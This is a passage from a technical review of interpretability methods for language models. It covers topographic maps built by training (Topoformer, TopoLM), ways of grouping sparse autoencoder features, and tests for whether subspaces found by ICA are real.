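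The method also works on BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on the surrounding text. One run of neighbouring axes covered years, hours, days, weekdays and months. ICA found these axes before the tour ordered them, so the order reflects relations already present among them, although the analyst chose to arrange them on a line.

### Maps made by training

Other researchers build the map into the network. Topographic variational autoencoders, which Keller and Welling introduced in 2021, keep topographic ICA's model of the sources almost unchanged but replace the linear mixing matrix with a neural network. This lets them learn maps of nonlinear features, but the theorems about linear mixtures no longer apply.

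*Topoformer* (2025) applies topographic organisation to language models. It arranges the units of each attention layer in space and restricts their connections to local neighbourhoods, in two steps called spatial querying and spatial reweighting. A version of BERT trained this way developed a topographic map in every layer without a significant loss of performance. The maps could also be aligned with activity in the language areas of human brains.

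*TopoLM* (2024) adds a term to the training objective that rewards nearby units for responding alike. The resulting model has separate clusters of units for nouns and verbs, and these clusters respond to concrete words but not to abstract ones, as in brain imaging studies.

These results show that a language model can work well with a map, but not whether an ordinary model has one, because the training procedure put the map there. The two maps also differ. *TopoLM* ran the noun and verb comparison on the BERT version of *Topoformer* and found no such spatial organisation. The layout seems to depend on the constraint as well as on the language.

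Grouping or ordering the units of a sparse autoencoder raises the same question. As a baseline, Huang and Hahn grouped the features after training by the angles between feature directions. Linking similar features in pairs produced a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, and none of these partitions was usable. The same chaining makes pairwise grouping of ICA outputs difficult. Spectral clustering, which divides the whole network of similarities at once, gave usable partitions, with average Gini coefficients from 0.31 to 0.56 depending on the settings.

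One could also group the units during training by penalising the length of each group's activation vector, as independent subspace analysis does. The groups would then be part of the design, so one would need to compare them with randomly assigned groups to show that they fit the network.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders order their units by requiring several nested portions of the dictionary, each starting from the first unit, to reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages early units to represent general properties and later ones to represent finer detail. Consecutive units need not be related, unlike neighbours on a topographic map. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and Han found that small portions of such dictionaries did worse than ICA when a classifier could use only a few units.

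### Telling a real subspace from a convenient one

A simple check is to repeat the search from different random starts and compare the resulting subspaces, rather than the axes inside them. One measure of agreement is the average squared length of unit vectors from one subspace after they are projected onto the other. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about 64/768, or 0.08, for two unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, so real agreement would be easy to recognise.

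Huang and Hahn start their search from the identity matrix and report no such comparison. In a side experiment, they used a version of the method that splits the space in two, and asking for parts of 25 and 75 dimensions gave quite different results from asking for 75 and 25. The two problems are the same apart from the labels, so the difference must come from the search. Finding the blocks of one GPT-2 layer takes about two hours on a single processor, so repeated runs are practical.

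Shafran and colleagues tried other ways of initialising their regions, but their main results come from one fitted model for each layer and size. Restarts matter even more for ICA because the number needed to find the right answer can grow quickly with dimension, as it does for pairwise mean independent sources. Repeated searches in one network test only the method. To learn whether networks generally develop the same blocks, researchers would also have to train the network again.

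To test whether two blocks act separately, one can patch block A, then block B, then both, and check whether the joint effect is the sum of the two individual effects. The experiment on Qwen shows that different blocks can affect different mechanisms, but it doesn't include the joint patch. If the effects didn't add up, the result would also be hard to interpret, because blocks that are independent in the data can still interact in a later layer. For example, if a later layer multiplies a value u from block A by a value v from block B, raising u from 1 to 2 changes the product by 1 when v = 1 and by 3 when v = 3.

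It is hard to show that a block predicts behaviour better than its separate directions. An unrestricted linear classifier given all of a block's coordinates makes the same predictions in every basis, so the block can't predict better than its full set of directions. It could have an advantage if the behaviour depends on a nonlinear quantity, such as the length of the projection, or if the classifier may use only a few units. In the second case, a fair comparison would count a 64-dimensional block as 64 numbers, not one. None of these studies makes that comparison. Shafran and colleagues' test with centres alone comes closest, and its outcome depended on the variable.

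Whether a single direction is enough may depend on the task as much as on the network. When a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, one direction and a threshold are enough to detect Monday, but moving every day forward by two is a rotation, which requires both dimensions of the plane.
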